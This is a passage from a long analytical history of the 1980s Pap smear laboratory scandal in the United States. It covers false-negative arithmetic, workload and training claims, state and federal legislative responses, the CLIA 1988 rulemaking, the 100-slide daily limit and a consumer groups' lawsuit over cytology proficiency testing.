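Virginia Cardin of Cancer Screening Services, defending the laboratory's work, told the Los Angeles Times that 5% to 6% of its "normal" slides were misread. This figure is the clearest example of a misleading denominator, since a newspaper reader could take it to mean that the laboratory was about 95% accurate.

Suppose that the laboratory reads 1,000 smears and correctly reports 50 as abnormal. It reports the other 950 as normal. If 5.5% of those are wrong, it has missed about 52 abnormal smears:

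false-negative rate = 52 ÷ (52 + 50) = 51%

The result depends on how many smears the laboratory originally reported as abnormal, which Cardin did not say, and on what the supervisor counted as a misreading. The last column of the table uses 1%, the upper limit that CDC later gave for serious misses in a typical second reading.

| Smears correctly reported as abnormal, per 1,000 | False-negative rate if 5.5% of normal reports are wrong | False-negative rate if 1% are wrong |
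|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 33% |
| 50 | 51% | 16% |
| 100 | 33% | 8% |

Cardin's supervisors were probably counting trivial changes. Koss thought that at most 10% of all smears showed any degree of abnormality. If a laboratory reported 50 abnormal smears in 1,000 and missed another 52, the total would be 10.2%, so the misses would have to include nearly every minor irregularity on the slides. If only one in five or six of those misses mattered, the false-negative rate would be about 16%, which is ordinary.

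Even on the favourable reading, if the laboratory reported 5% of its 855,000 smears in 1987 as abnormal and 1% of the rest were wrong, about 8,100 reports missed a significant abnormality. Rechecking a tenth of the normal slides would correct at most about 800 of them. At Cardin's own error rate of 5% to 6%, about 40,000 misread slides would have gone uncorrected that year.

### The claims about workload and training

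The Washington documentary claimed that workloads were two to three times the recommended 80 slides a day, or 160 to 240. That range overlaps the estimates from the Inspector General's specialists and from the head of the California cytotechnologists' association. In a 7.5-hour day without breaks, 160 slides would allow 2.8 minutes each and 240 would allow less than two, well short of Koss's five-minute minimum.

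These sources may not be independent, because specialists and reporters were probably talking to the same small group of people. No one counted how many slide readers worked at such a pace. Koss complained in his paper about "sensational press reports", but he had so little else to go on that he relied on the *Journal* for evidence that laboratories were exceeding the recommended workload.

Whitelaw warned women against using a laboratory that read only an occasional smear, because its staff would lack practice. He added that beyond some volume "the quality begins to drop off", but nobody had measured what that volume was.

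The claim that laboratories used untrained staff is harder to check. The Virginia Board of Health Professions, drawing on a 1988 Institute of Medicine study, reported that laboratory employers often accepted on-the-job training instead of formal credentials. The usual surveys missed these workers because they relied on the records of professional bodies. In 1987, only five states regulated medical technologists, the general laboratory workforce. Laboratories could therefore easily have employed untrained slide readers, but there was no reliable count of how many did.

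### The profession's objections

Bill Cleveland, the spokesman for the California Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that there would always be false negatives and "no way to outlaw it". The pathologist DeMay, who directed cytopathology at the University of Chicago, also said in CancerNetwork's *Could Lawsuits Kill Inexpensive Imperfect Pap Test* that even the finest laboratories make diagnostic errors. He considered a false-negative rate of 5% to 10% an admirable goal and a rate below 15% to 20% a realistic standard. He argued that judging a laboratory by one missed case sets a standard of no errors, and he wanted courts to consider its overall performance.

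Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that laboratories miss 10% of abnormal slides at random, which would be a good record. A woman with a lasting abnormality would then have a one in 1,000 chance of having three slides in a row misread. About 50 million American women had smears each year. If 1% of them had such an abnormality, 500 women would have three misreadings in a row, enough cases for a reporter to fill a series, even if no laboratory was unusually careless.

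Critics also argued that a few cases did not justify a law. Pamela Nash of the American Association of Clinical Chemists called the 1988 Act "legislation by anecdote, not by overwhelming evidence", according to Mahkorn, who adds that one witness at the hearings, a woman with cervical cancer, had brought a malpractice suit in which an expert reviewer found no laboratory error.

The objection is stronger for the other tests Bogdanich covered. Mahkorn cites a 1992 search of the medical literature that found only one study of how testing errors affected patients. The study took place in a hospital, and none of its 328 patients was harmed. Another test can usually correct a wrong cholesterol result, but a missed cancer may have spread by the time anyone finds it.

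*A Woman's Worry* (1993), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports a third defence from cytologists, that none of the Pap mills at fault was accredited by the American Society of Cytology or the College of American Pathologists. Both bodies opposed CLIA 1988, and cytologists would have preferred a rule requiring unaccredited laboratories to join an existing accreditation programme.

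This does not show that accreditation prevented errors. The Inspector General's office noted that most laboratories accredited by the College were in hospitals. A commercial laboratory chosen at random would therefore probably have lacked accreditation too, regardless of its quality.

Doctors also worried that bad publicity would frighten women away from a test that worked. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists (1999) later estimated that 80% of cervical cancer deaths were among women who had never had a smear or had not had one for five years. Even if each smear missed 40% of lesions, the top of Bogdanich's range, three independent yearly smears would all miss only 6.4% of them. A woman who stopped having smears because of the news would have lost far more protection than she would have by relying on most careless laboratories.

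### Rereading the old slides

Defenders of the reporting answered the charge that it relied on anecdotes by pointing out that a misread Pap smear leaves physical evidence. The cells stay on the glass slide for years, so another pathologist can check whether the first reader missed something, whereas a patient who suspects an error in an old blood test usually has only the number on the report.

In 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported the case of Loretta Embree. Three laboratories in southern California had read her smears, and for four years she was told that they were normal. A fourth laboratory then found a smear abnormal, and she needed surgery to freeze the affected tissue. Another pathologist reexamined her slides and told her that laboratories had misdiagnosed at least four since 1984 and that three of those reported as normal should have been called abnormal. Embree complained to the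 state health department, which confirmed that it was looking into the allegations.

Researchers had done the same with groups of patients. Koss describes a study by Martin of 76 invasive cancers found in San Diego and Imperial counties in 1967. Old smears were available in only 13 cases, and laboratories had wrongly reported ten of those as negative. Martin attributed 42 of the 76 cancers at least partly to doctors' mistakes, most often failing to examine the woman or take a smear. Many of the women had also not gone for regular examinations.

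Rereading is limited as evidence because it depends on someone having kept the slides, and storage rules varied greatly from state to state. In Martin's study, 63 of the 76 women had no smear to review, either because none had survived or because nobody had taken one.

The other problem is hindsight. A pathologist who knows that a woman later developed cancer will search her old slide harder than anyone could in a normal working day, and will give more weight to a few odd cells. Embree's pathologist probably knew about her later result. The Alberta researchers guarded against this in the 1990s by mixing in normal slides, and they still found 42 women whose slides the laboratory had wrongly passed.

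Carefully rereading a Pap smear can show that a laboratory made a mistake, but not that the mistake was negligent or that the laboratory made more mistakes than its competitors did.

### Why the story persuaded people

Bogdanich wrote about Janice Johnson in the first sentence of a national newspaper article. Most readers had no way to judge a false-negative rate, but they could understand her death. Senator Javits had put a lawsuit with a similar story on the record in 1975, but it was one case in a hearing about laboratory tests of every kind, and it led to no law.

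The women in these stories were also hard to blame, because they had followed their doctors' advice. Dorothy Rosenthal, the chief of cytology at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that she had "a cupboard full of cases" of women who had gone back for smear after smear and still died. Most women who died of cervical cancer, however, had gone without screening, so no laboratory could be accused of misreading their smears.

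The explanation was also easy to follow. A laboratory that charged little and paid its readers by the slide made money when they hurried. Hurrying was a plausible cause of error, but no study showed that readers on piecework missed more than readers on a salary. People could more easily picture a tired woman at a microscope in the evening, after a full day's work elsewhere, than understand the difference between a sampling error and a laboratory error.

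The story also concerned a test that women of every class took routinely and trusted, so anyone with a recent normal result could wonder who had read it. Virginia's legislators wrote that most women believed a negative smear meant they did not have cancer.

The Virginia Board thought press coverage of laboratories was often sensational, but that reporters were increasingly backing up their exposés with reliable documentation. It found the problems easier to identify than their causes.

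Virginians who had followed the *Journal* and Channel 4 reports learned that no state law covered private laboratories that read Pap smears, and many quickly contacted their representatives. According to the Virginia General Assembly, members at the 1988 session introduced five resolutions to study laboratories or their staff and a bill to regulate cytotechnologists. They approved two of the studies. The subcommittee that carried out one of them found some signs that the controversy had made people even less willing to become cytotechnologists, when the state already had too few.

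## 1988: the hearings and the passage of the law

Congress took up the issue of Pap smears three days after *Newsweek* covered it. It held hearings from January to July 1988 and passed a law in October, which President Reagan signed two days short of a year after the *Journal*'s front-page article. Although the scandal was mainly about one test in commercial laboratories, the law regulated nearly every laboratory that tested human specimens, including those in about 100,000 doctors' offices.

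### From the first hearing to the signature

The first hearing, on 28 January, was about women's cancers. Senators discussed mammography and problems with Pap tests, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Cancer Detection in Women* (1988). The House took up the broader subject of clinical laboratories in two hearings, on 10 March and 27 July, before the Committee on Energy and Commerce's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. *Clinical laboratories* (1988) is the 552-page record of both House hearings.

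The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported in July that witnesses that year had described overworked, unqualified staff and potentially fatal mistakes. According to Mahkorn, Senator Brock Adams of Washington called one of the witnesses, a woman with cervical cancer.

When Richard Kusserow, the Inspector General of HHS, testified on the pending bills, he released drafts of two reports by his office. In the draft on independent laboratories, the office recommended national pass marks for proficiency tests and penalties milder than expulsion from Medicare. For Pap smears, it recommended compulsory proficiency testing and guidelines on workload, on which specimens a laboratory should accept, and on what a doctor must tell the laboratory about the patient. The draft on doctors' own laboratories, from June 1988, later became *Quality Assurance Physician Office Labs* (1989). In it, the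 office proposed that the government regulate laboratories according to the difficulty of their tests, regardless of where they were or how few tests they did.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act* (1988) records that the House health subcommittee considered three bills on 6 July. William Roper, the head of HCFA, told members that HHS would propose its own standards for proficiency testing, staff qualifications and quality assurance later that summer. For Pap smears, the standards might also limit workloads and require more supervision.

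HHS published its proposal on 5 August. The LIMSWiki article *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments* quotes its aims, which included removing outdated requirements and relying more on measured results and less on formal credentials. HHS was therefore proposing to loosen the rules on who could work in a laboratory during a scandal about untrained staff. But almost three-quarters of the state officials whom Kusserow's office surveyed thought the existing personnel standards were appropriate for independent laboratories. However, the proposal also contained national standards for proficiency testing and comprehensive guidelines for Pap smears. HHS had based the proposal on the older statutes and had to revise it after Congress changed them, so LIMSWiki is mistaken in treating the 1988 law as the proposal's final form.

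By September each chamber had a bill out of committee. The House bill, H.R. 5150, came from the Democrats John Dingell, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden. In Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1988), issued on 13 September, the administration said it believed it could achieve the same goals by rule but would not object to the bill. It said the bill was compatible with its August proposal and gave the HHS secretary "considerable flexibility".

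Instead of either committee's bill, Congress passed H.R. 5471, which the Virginia General Assembly described as a compromise between many interests. In *Consumer Federation of America v. Dept. of Health*, a ruling on how HHS had carried out the law, federal judge Kessler (1995) wrote that the House introduced and passed the compromise on 6 October, the Senate passed it on 11 October, and no conference report explained the final wording.

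The House and Senate had disagreed over whether HHS must vary staff qualifications with the harm that a wrong result could do. The Senate bill used the word "may", while the House bill used "shall". The final wording, "shall, as appropriate", left the disagreement unresolved. Kessler called it contradictory, and consumer groups were still arguing with HHS over it in court seven years later.

Hansen and Lavanty wrote in a journal for laboratory scientists that Congress passed the law "overwhelmingly". A similar bill had passed the Senate in 1976 but failed in the House. This time the administration did not oppose the law, and organisations of doctors had begun to accept that regulation was coming. In a 1986 conference paper that Kusserow's office quotes as typical of these organisations' view, Loschen and Steindel asked for reasonable rules that were as voluntary as possible, with private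 bodies in charge and the government accepting their approval. The law granted part of this by letting laboratories qualify through private accreditation, but the cytologists' and pathologists' own accrediting bodies still opposed it.

### Why the law covered every laboratory

In its *General Program Description*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which now enforces the law, traces the law's origin to bad cytology laboratories. Those laboratories explain why Congress acted in 1988, but not why it included a family doctor's blood sugar tests. Hansen and Lavanty also mention news stories about inaccurate cholesterol tests and concerns about unregulated laboratories. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists four tests that the press and Congress had questioned: Pap smears, cholesterol tests, employee drug tests and AIDS antibody tests.

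Poor laboratory work was not the main problem with one of the four, the AIDS test, which the College of American Pathologists considered among the most accurate available. CDC researchers estimated what would happen if all 3.8 million Americans who married each year took the test. About 1,600 would test positive, and 400 of those results would be false. In addition, 100 infected people would test negative. Only one result in 7,600 would be wrong, but a quarter of the positive results would be false because so few of the people tested would be infected.

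Still, a member of Congress who had heard about all four tests could reasonably conclude that the trouble lay with laboratories in general. A law confined to Pap smears would have ignored the other complaints. (The final Act exempted laboratories that did only drug testing and already had certification to test federal employees.)

Officials also had general plans ready. CDC submitted its proposal for uniform national proficiency tests to HHS in December 1987, but Kusserow's office cites a version dated August 1987, three months before the front-page story on Pap smears. The plan was not a response to the Pap smear scandal, though the *Journal*'s February article on laboratory errors had already appeared and may have had some influence. The plan covered every laboratory under Medicare and CLIA 1967, and CDC wanted to use it to identify those whose performance was "a threat to public health".

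The campaign to regulate testing in doctors' offices was older still, and it began with Medicare billing. Doctors used to buy tests from independent laboratories at a discount and bill Medicare a higher price, until Congress banned this in 1984. Many doctors then did more tests themselves, which cheap desktop machines had made easier. A temporary freeze on Medicare's payments to doctors also encouraged this, because it did not apply to laboratory tests.

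Independent laboratories complained to Congress that they were losing work to competitors that did not have to meet the same standards. In June 1987 their trade association submitted a paper calling for legislation. Later that year, before its first hearing on Pap smears, Congress included a provision in a budget law requiring any doctor's office that did more than 5,000 tests a year to meet Medicare quality standards from 1990.

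The HHS Office of Inspector General thought the 5,000-test rule was impractical. Congress had not defined a test, so a panel of several measurements on one blood sample could count as one test or several. HCFA would also have had to rely on doctors to report how many tests they did. Estimates of the number of office laboratories ranged from 20,000 to 200,000. The Inspector General's office telephoned a random sample of 200 doctors and estimated that there were 98,400, of which about 34,000 did 5,000 tests or more. Both figures are rough because the sample was small.

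A volume limit was also a poor guide to risk. It would exempt an office that did a difficult test only occasionally, although its staff had little practice, and impose the full standards on one that did thousands of simple urine tests. Most of the 79 state officials, professional associations and manufacturers that Kusserow's office consulted wanted some federal regulation of all laboratories, and many preferred to base it on the difficulty of the tests. Congress adopted that principle, with a waiver for laboratories that did only simple tests with little risk of error.

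Kusserow's office had intended to regulate these laboratories through Medicare, which would have covered only doctors who billed the programme. In the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988*, Congress instead rewrote the laboratory section of the Public Health Service Act, so coverage no longer depended on whether a laboratory billed Medicare.

Under the Act, laboratories pay fees to cover the cost of the programme, so Congress could extend regulation without finding much new money. HCFA spent about $8.1 million a year inspecting 4,500 independent laboratories, at $1,800 a visit. At that price, inspecting 34,000 doctors' offices would have cost another $61 million. Kusserow's office had calculated that an annual fee of $425 per laboratory would pay for inspecting the independent laboratories and a sample of the offices.

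Pap smears were also a reason to include doctors' offices in the law. In 1985 and 1986, more than 45% of the smears billed to Medicare were coded as work done in a doctor's office. These codes were often wrong, and independent laboratories probably read many of the slides. But if even a fraction of the claims were accurate, a law aimed only at commercial laboratories would have missed many smears.

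Opponents later tried to bring the law closer to the problem that had prompted it. ProPublica's *S.1068* (1997) summarises a Senate bill that would have exempted laboratories in doctors' offices unless they read Pap smears. The bill never left committee.

### Virginia's studies and California's slide limit

State legislators were also working on the problem. Virginia's House of Delegates approved a study of slide readers on 4 February, a week after the first Senate hearing, and the state senate agreed on 2 March. The five resolutions introduced that session led to two studies, this one and a study of laboratory testing as a whole, which went to a joint subcommittee of legislators and doctors.

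The joint subcommittee met six times and heard from practising doctors, the state's cytology society, the president of the College of American Pathologists and a commercial laboratory company, among others. Experts disagreed over whether to rely on state regulation, federal regulation or voluntary programmes. The subcommittee's members wanted Virginia to aim for 100% accuracy, which is impossible for Pap smears if the CDC was right that human readers miss at least 5% of abnormal slides.

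Congress had passed its law by the time both groups reported in January 1989. The Virginia Board of Health Professions postponed a final recommendation on licensing slide readers until it could see the effects of the federal reforms, and the joint subcommittee agreed. The Board was wary of some proposals because it could not always tell genuine reform from "self-serving opportunism".

The Board also pointed out a weakness in leaving the matter to the states. A bad laboratory could leave a strict state and keep operating from another. Slides are easy to mail, and Virginia's public clinics sent theirs to Texas.

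California already had a daily limit and was trying to close its loopholes. In April 1988 its Assembly Health Committee received five bills on the quality of Pap smears. Members combined them into a compromise bill by Sally Tanner and Jackie Speier that would have limited each reader to 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year. It passed the committee by the narrowest margin, according to the Los Angeles Times, and in May it was awaiting a vote in another committee.

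Michael Arnold, the spokesman for the laboratories' state association, called the limits of 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year arbitrary because slide readers differ in ability. He had a point, since no controlled study had established where accuracy begins to fall. But professional organisations recommended the daily limit of 80, and the yearly limit was well above the 12,000 cases that Koss supported. A person reading 80 slides a day would take about 238 working days to reach 19,000, so the yearly limit would hardly have affected anyone with a normal full-time job.

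Virginia Cardin of Cancer Screening Services accepted a limit of 80 to 100 slides but warned that it would hurt slow readers. Cardin argued that a laboratory would have no reason to hire someone who read fewer slides if another person could reliably read 80. Employers might treat a legal maximum as the expected pace, but without an effective limit, a slow reader has to compete with people who read 150 or 200, which is worse.

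The industry supported the rest of the compromise, including a proficiency test for readers, a ban on reading slides outside licensed laboratories, and a requirement that out-of-state laboratories receiving slides from California doctors hold California licences. These measures would have cost an established California laboratory much less than a limit on output, and the licensing rule might have protected it from cheaper competitors.

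Doctors were less supportive. The California Medical Association opposed a separate bill by Senator Milton Marks in committee, and the committee removed the bill's daily limit. An aide to Marks hoped to win the industry's support for putting a limit back. In May, the association was still reviewing the Tanner-Speier compromise.

An enforceable limit would have been hard to introduce. Donald York, the head of the cytotechnologists' association, believed that about 150 readers in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs. If each had read 80 slides a day instead of 150 to 250, other readers would have had to take on 10,500 to 25,500 slides a day. That would have required 130 to 320 more readers, and California had only nine students in training. Eileen King, a professor of medicine in San Francisco who was studying the shortage, called it a crisis.

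### "Legislation by anecdote"

Pamela Nash of the American Association of Clinical Chemists made this charge against CLIA 1988 in a discussion that *Clinical Chemistry* published in 1992. Reason likewise attributed the law to several deaths after false negative smears. Individual cases helped put the subject before Congress, but the House committee's report on its bill, which Kessler quotes, lists five problems, and members had evidence beyond individual cases for all of them.

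| Problem in the House committee's report | Evidence that existed in 1988 |
|---|---|
| A flawed system for checking and enforcing federal standards | Audits by the HHS Office of Inspector General in 1981 and 1988 |
| No regulation of tens of thousands of laboratories | The exemptions in the federal statutes, and 34 states with no law on doctors' laboratories |
| Ineffective proficiency testing | Different pass marks in different states, and signs in 27 states that laboratories gave test samples special treatment |
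| Inadequate oversight of cervical cancer screening | Special oversight of Pap smears in only a tenth of states |
| Conflicts of interest that could reduce quality | The Senate's 1976 investigation of kickbacks, and doctors' mark-ups on tests |

Nash's criticism does not apply well to these findings. Most of them concern how the government supervised laboratories, which Congress could establish by reading the statutes and asking the states.

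There was less evidence that weak supervision harmed patients. Researchers had shown that laboratories missed many abnormal Pap smear slides, and a missed cancer can kill, but no study had shown that regulated laboratories missed fewer. For most other tests, hardly anyone had measured the harm.

The case for regulating laboratories in doctors' offices was the most anecdotal. The HHS Office of Inspector General wrote that many of the people it interviewed told stories like those Congress had heard. In one, an employee in a doctor's office telephoned an equipment manufacturer to ask where to get the serum for a test, not realising that it came from the patient's blood. Some of those interviewed represented laboratories that competed with doctors' offices. The Inspector General also cited two studies of training. In one, about two-thirds of the people doing tests in these laboratories had little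 or no formal laboratory training, and in the other the share was 44%. Poor training is a reason to expect errors, but these figures do not measure how often errors occurred.

Congress seems to have known how much was uncertain. In the same Act that imposed these requirements, it ordered HHS to study whether proficiency testing worked, whether staff qualifications and quality control programmes made results more accurate, and how wrong results affected patients' diagnosis and treatment. HHS had to report by May 1990.

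Legislating without better data was defensible for Pap smears. The data did not exist partly because nobody required laboratories to collect it, and a woman with a missed lesion could not wait for the research. The argument is harder to make for routine tests in doctors' offices, where a doctor who doubts a result can usually repeat the test.

Critics also attacked the story of Senator Adams's witness. William Hamlin of the College of American Pathologists said in the 1992 discussion that a malpractice reviewer had found no laboratory error in her case. Mahkorn repeats the claim without identifying the reviewer or saying which side had hired them. If Hamlin was right, Congress heard at least one story that did not support the bill, but none of the five findings depended on her case.

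### Could regulators already have closed the Pap mills?

Hamlin also argued that the law was unnecessary because HCFA and CDC already had jurisdiction over the Pap mills under CLIA 1967 and "could have closed any one of them at any time". According to Mahkorn, no witness from either agency had admitted this to Congress.

He was largely right about jurisdiction. Many high-volume laboratories must have taken slides from other states or billed Medicare, and doing either would have made them subject to federal rules. But those rules did not apply to a laboratory that read only local slides for patients with private insurance. In California, 1,080 of the 2,000 licensed laboratories had no Medicare certification, although most of them were probably not Pap mills.

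HCFA also needed grounds to close a laboratory. Federal rules did not limit workloads, so having a reader examine 250 slides in a day was not itself a violation. The rules also did not require a proficiency test in cytology that a careless laboratory could fail. HCFA could have enforced the 10% rescreening rule more strictly, or argued that a laboratory had too few trained people for its volume of work, which Medicare's conditions prohibited. The staffing argument would have been hard to win without an official figure for how many slides one person could safely read.

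Expelling a laboratory was slow, even with good grounds. After an inspector found a fault, the state had ten days to notify the laboratory, which then had 19 days to dispute the finding or submit a plan to correct it. The plan usually allowed another 45 days. One state official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that "the back and forth can go on for years". HCFA did expel some laboratories, but saying it could do so "at any time" is an exaggeration.

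States with their own licensing laws found it easier to act, because HCFA's procedures gave laboratories more opportunities to contest a decision. Only five states could impose fines. An inspector from New Jersey, which could fine laboratories up to $250 a day, reported good cooperation and said the state had won every case. When the 1988 Act passed, HHS was still writing the rules for milder penalties that Congress had ordered in 1987. Hamlin therefore overlooks the lack of any practical penalty for a laboratory that was bad but did not warrant closure.

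The administration's better argument against a new law was that HHS could rewrite its own rules. The August proposal showed that existing statutes allowed HHS to issue detailed guidelines for Pap smears, which would have applied to any laboratory that billed Medicare or worked across state lines. HHS could have issued them after the Inspector General's 1981 audit.

New rules could not have created the uniform system the administration said it could achieve, because the older statutes exempted most doctors' offices and even the 1987 budget law would have reached only the busiest ones. In its June 1988 draft, Kusserow's office told HCFA to ask Congress for authority over the rest. A rule would also have been easier to abandon than a statute, as CDC had shown by dropping its cytology examination.

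## 1988 to 2005: from the statute to working rules

In CLIA 1988, Congress told HHS what its new laboratory rules had to cover and when they had to take effect, but let the department set nearly all the numbers. HHS did not finish the main rules until 1992. Congress had also ordered testing of individual Pap smear readers, but no federally approved test existed outside Maryland until 2005.

### Certificates, inspections and fines

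The U.S. Congress made it illegal to accept a human specimen for medical testing without a federal certificate that covered that kind of test. A certificate lasted up to two years. To get one, a laboratory had to tell HHS which tests it did, how many it did, what methods it used and how its staff had trained.

A laboratory that did only simple tests with little risk of error could apply for a certificate of waiver, which freed it from the quality standards and from routine inspection. Any other laboratory could accept a government inspection every two years or join a private, non-profit accreditation programme whose standards HHS judged at least as strict as its own. HHS had to check the accreditors by inspecting a sample of the laboratories they accredited each year. It could also exempt laboratories in a state whose laws were strict enough.

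Laboratories without a waiver had to take proficiency tests, normally every quarter, with the same pass marks nationwide. State inspectors had long suspected laboratories of giving the test samples special treatment, so each laboratory now had to agree to handle them like patients' specimens. A laboratory that deliberately sent a test sample to another laboratory would lose its certificate for at least a year.

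HCFA had never fined a laboratory for poor work. The Act let HHS impose a plan of correction, charge a laboratory for on-site monitoring, or fine it up to $10,000 for each violation or each day of serious non-compliance. If patients faced an imminent and serious risk, HHS could suspend the laboratory's certificate before holding a hearing. The owner of a laboratory that lost its certificate could not own or run another for two years, which made it harder for owners to close in one state and reopen in another. Deliberate violations carried up to a year in prison, or three years for a repeat offence.

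Congress also wanted doctors and patients to see how laboratories performed. HHS had to give proficiency test results to anyone who asked and publish a list each year of the laboratories it had punished. For Pap smears, the test results were little help in choosing a laboratory, because the test HHS designed graded individual readers rather than laboratories.

### Eight requirements for Pap smears

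According to CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), cytology was the only branch of laboratory work for which Congress wrote specific standards into the Act. The Act required HHS to include eight provisions in its rules, and each corresponds to a fault that reporters, auditors or specialists had described.

| What the rules had to include | The fault in the 1980s |
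|---|---|
| A maximum number of slides per person in 24 hours | Piecework, and readers with two jobs who examined 150 to 250 slides a day |
| Records of each reader's slides and hours | Nobody had counted how many readers worked at such a pace |
| Criteria for rescreening, such as random checks, checks on women at high risk, and rereading a woman's earlier slides after an abnormal result | Laboratories chose which tenth of their normal slides to recheck |
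| Periodic tests of individual readers, with and without notice | Few readers had to take any test |
| Procedures for detecting badly prepared slides, refusing to diagnose from them and telling the doctor | Laboratories reported results from inadequate smears |
| All screening on the premises of a certified laboratory | Readers took slides home, where nobody supervised them |
| Storage of slides for a period set by HHS | Storage rules varied from state to state, and old slides were often missing |
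| Periodic inspection by people able to judge cytology | Only a tenth of states gave Pap smears any special oversight |

Congress still allowed laboratories to pay by the slide, so readers could earn more by hurrying, but only up to the daily limit. Unlike California's limit, the federal one covered all of a reader's jobs combined, so a reader could no longer double it by working evenings for a second employer. This was difficult to enforce because neither employer would normally see the other's records.

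The test of individual readers was the most ambitious of the eight requirements. Congress wanted it to take place, "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions", a phrase that two courts later considered. The House committee had expected difficulties. In its report, quoted in CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), it told HHS to develop a cytology test or get someone else to do so, and not to exempt any kind of laboratory work merely because no proficiency test for it existed yet.

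### The rules of 1990 and 1992

The cytology standards were due to take effect on 1 January 1990, but HHS did not publish its first version until 14 March 1990, as part of a general revision of laboratory rules that it had proposed in August 1988. More than 1,600 people and organisations commented on that proposal, and HHS dropped its plan to loosen staff qualifications at independent laboratories (Federal Register, 1990). The rules came into force on 10 September 1990, but only for laboratories already under Medicare, Medicaid or CLIA 1967.

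Congress had meanwhile scrapped the threshold of 5,000 tests a year for regulating doctors' offices, less than two weeks before it was due to take effect. All laboratories that billed Medicare would instead have to meet the requirements of CLIA 1988, which HHS had not yet written.

HHS proposed those rules in May 1990 and received about 60,000 comments. The proposal would have sorted tests into three levels, partly by how much harm a wrong result could do, and required better-qualified staff at each level. About 14,470 comments addressed this scheme, and more than 95% of them opposed it, according to Wald (1996) in *Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen v. US Department of Health*, an appeals court ruling on the final rules. Many people found the harm criterion too vague to apply consistently.

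In the final rules of 28 February 1992, HHS sorted tests by difficulty instead. It scored each test from one to three on seven measures, such as the training and judgment it required, and classed any test with more than 12 points in total as highly complex. All cytology fell into that class. The final rules waived eight tests, down from 28 in the proposal. Most of the rules took effect on 1 September 1992. By Mahkorn's count, the 13-page Act had produced 1,600 pages of regulation.

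| Due date in the Act | What Congress ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Cytology standards | In force from September 1990 for laboratories already under federal rules, and from September 1992 for the rest |
| 1 January 1990 | Standards for testing individual readers | Approved testing began in Maryland in 1995 and nationally in 2005 |
| 1 April 1990 | First annual list of punished laboratories | HHS was still promising a list for 1989 to 1992 while consumer groups were suing over it |
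| 1 May 1990 | Report on five studies | HHS had begun none of them by 1992, according to Mahkorn |

Specialists had criticised the rule that laboratories reread a random sample of at least 10% of each cytotechnologist's normal slides, but HHS kept it and required the sample to include some slides from women at high risk. HHS also adopted the check that Koss preferred. Whenever a smear showed a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory had to reread all the woman's available normal slides from the previous five years. This look-back comes too late to prevent a delay in that woman's diagnosis, but it directs the second reader to slides that are likely to contain a missed lesion, whereas most slides in a random sample come from healthy women.

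Laboratories had to keep slides for five years to make these checks possible. Each year they also had to compare every reader's results with the laboratory's overall results. This could expose a reader who was less careful than the others, but not a laboratory where everyone hurried. The Air Force, by contrast, had found its weak centres by comparing them with one another.

The 1992 rules also set the first uniform qualifications for cytotechnologists. According to the Federal Register (1994), some hospital laboratories had previously faced no federal requirements for these workers. New cytotechnologists needed either professional certification or a degree or diploma from an accredited school of cytotechnology. HHS let many experienced cytotechnologists qualify in other ways and gave the rest two years to meet the requirements, which kept the staff shortage from suddenly getting worse.

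### Had HHS begun the studies that Congress ordered?

Mahkorn writes that HHS had not started any of the five studies of laboratory standards and errors when it published the 1992 rules, and that officials complained that they had no money for them. Mahkorn opposed the law and gives no source for this, but may have known it firsthand as a former senior health official at HHS under President George H. W. Bush.

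Other evidence is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. In December 1993, a federal advisory committee was still recommending research into whether cytology proficiency tests worked. CDC did not commission a study comparing readers' test scores with their daily work until January 1995. In the 1992 rules, HHS conceded that it had no irrefutable evidence that the rules would tangibly improve laboratories or public health.

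Mahkorn's complaint that HHS regulated first and left the research for later applies to the Act as well. Congress wanted the standards in force by January 1990, four months before the studies were due, so it cannot have expected the results to guide the first set of rules. The results could have guided the final version, which HHS published almost two years after the deadline for the studies.

### The limit of 100 slides

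HHS set the limit at 100 slides in 24 hours, read over at least eight hours. The limit fell in proportion for anyone who read for less time, so a person who read for three hours in the evening could examine at most 37 slides. Each laboratory's supervising pathologist also had to set an individual limit for every reader, and HHS stated that 100 was an absolute maximum, not a target.

HHS gave little explanation for the 100-slide limit. In HCFA's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2000), a later defence of the rules, the department wrote that the limit was meant to give readers enough time for each slide, but cited no study that favoured 100 over 80 or 120. The figure may come from the customary minimum of five minutes a slide, which would allow 96 slides in eight hours.

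The limit of 100 slides a day was looser than the 80 that professional organisations recommended. HHS set no yearly maximum, so a person who read 100 slides a day for 240 working days would examine 24,000 a year, twice the number of cases that the American Society of Cytology had proposed. Still, the rule prohibited the 160 to 240 slides a day that the press had reported. Inspectors could also enforce it by counting slides, without having to argue over whether a laboratory had enough staff.

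The shortage of readers may have been a reason not to set a lower limit, since a laboratory needs 25% more reading time with a limit of 80 slides a day than with a limit of 100. There is no evidence that HHS chose 100 for this reason.

The daily limit came to depend on how slides were prepared and read. Under the 1992 rules, a slide counted as half a slide if a new preparation method spread the cells over half the usual area or less, so a person could read up to 200 of them a day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the Food and Drug Administration set a limit of 200 slides a day for a machine-assisted system it approved in 2003, and 170 for another about five years later. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed standards with a lower limit of 80 gynecologic slides a day.

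### Five slides an hour: the consumer groups' lawsuit

In January 1993 the consumer groups Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America sued HHS, arguing that its rules were too weak. They complained that HHS had ignored the consequences of wrong results when it set staff qualifications, and that it had not published the list of punished laboratories. They also argued that HHS's test for Pap smear readers did not resemble normal work.

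Readers had two hours to examine the test's ten slides. The consumer groups compared this pace with the one HHS allowed at work.

| | Work at the maximum pace | Proficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per hour | 12.5 | 5 |
| Average time per slide | 4.8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Share of slides that are abnormal | about 5% | 30% to 60% |

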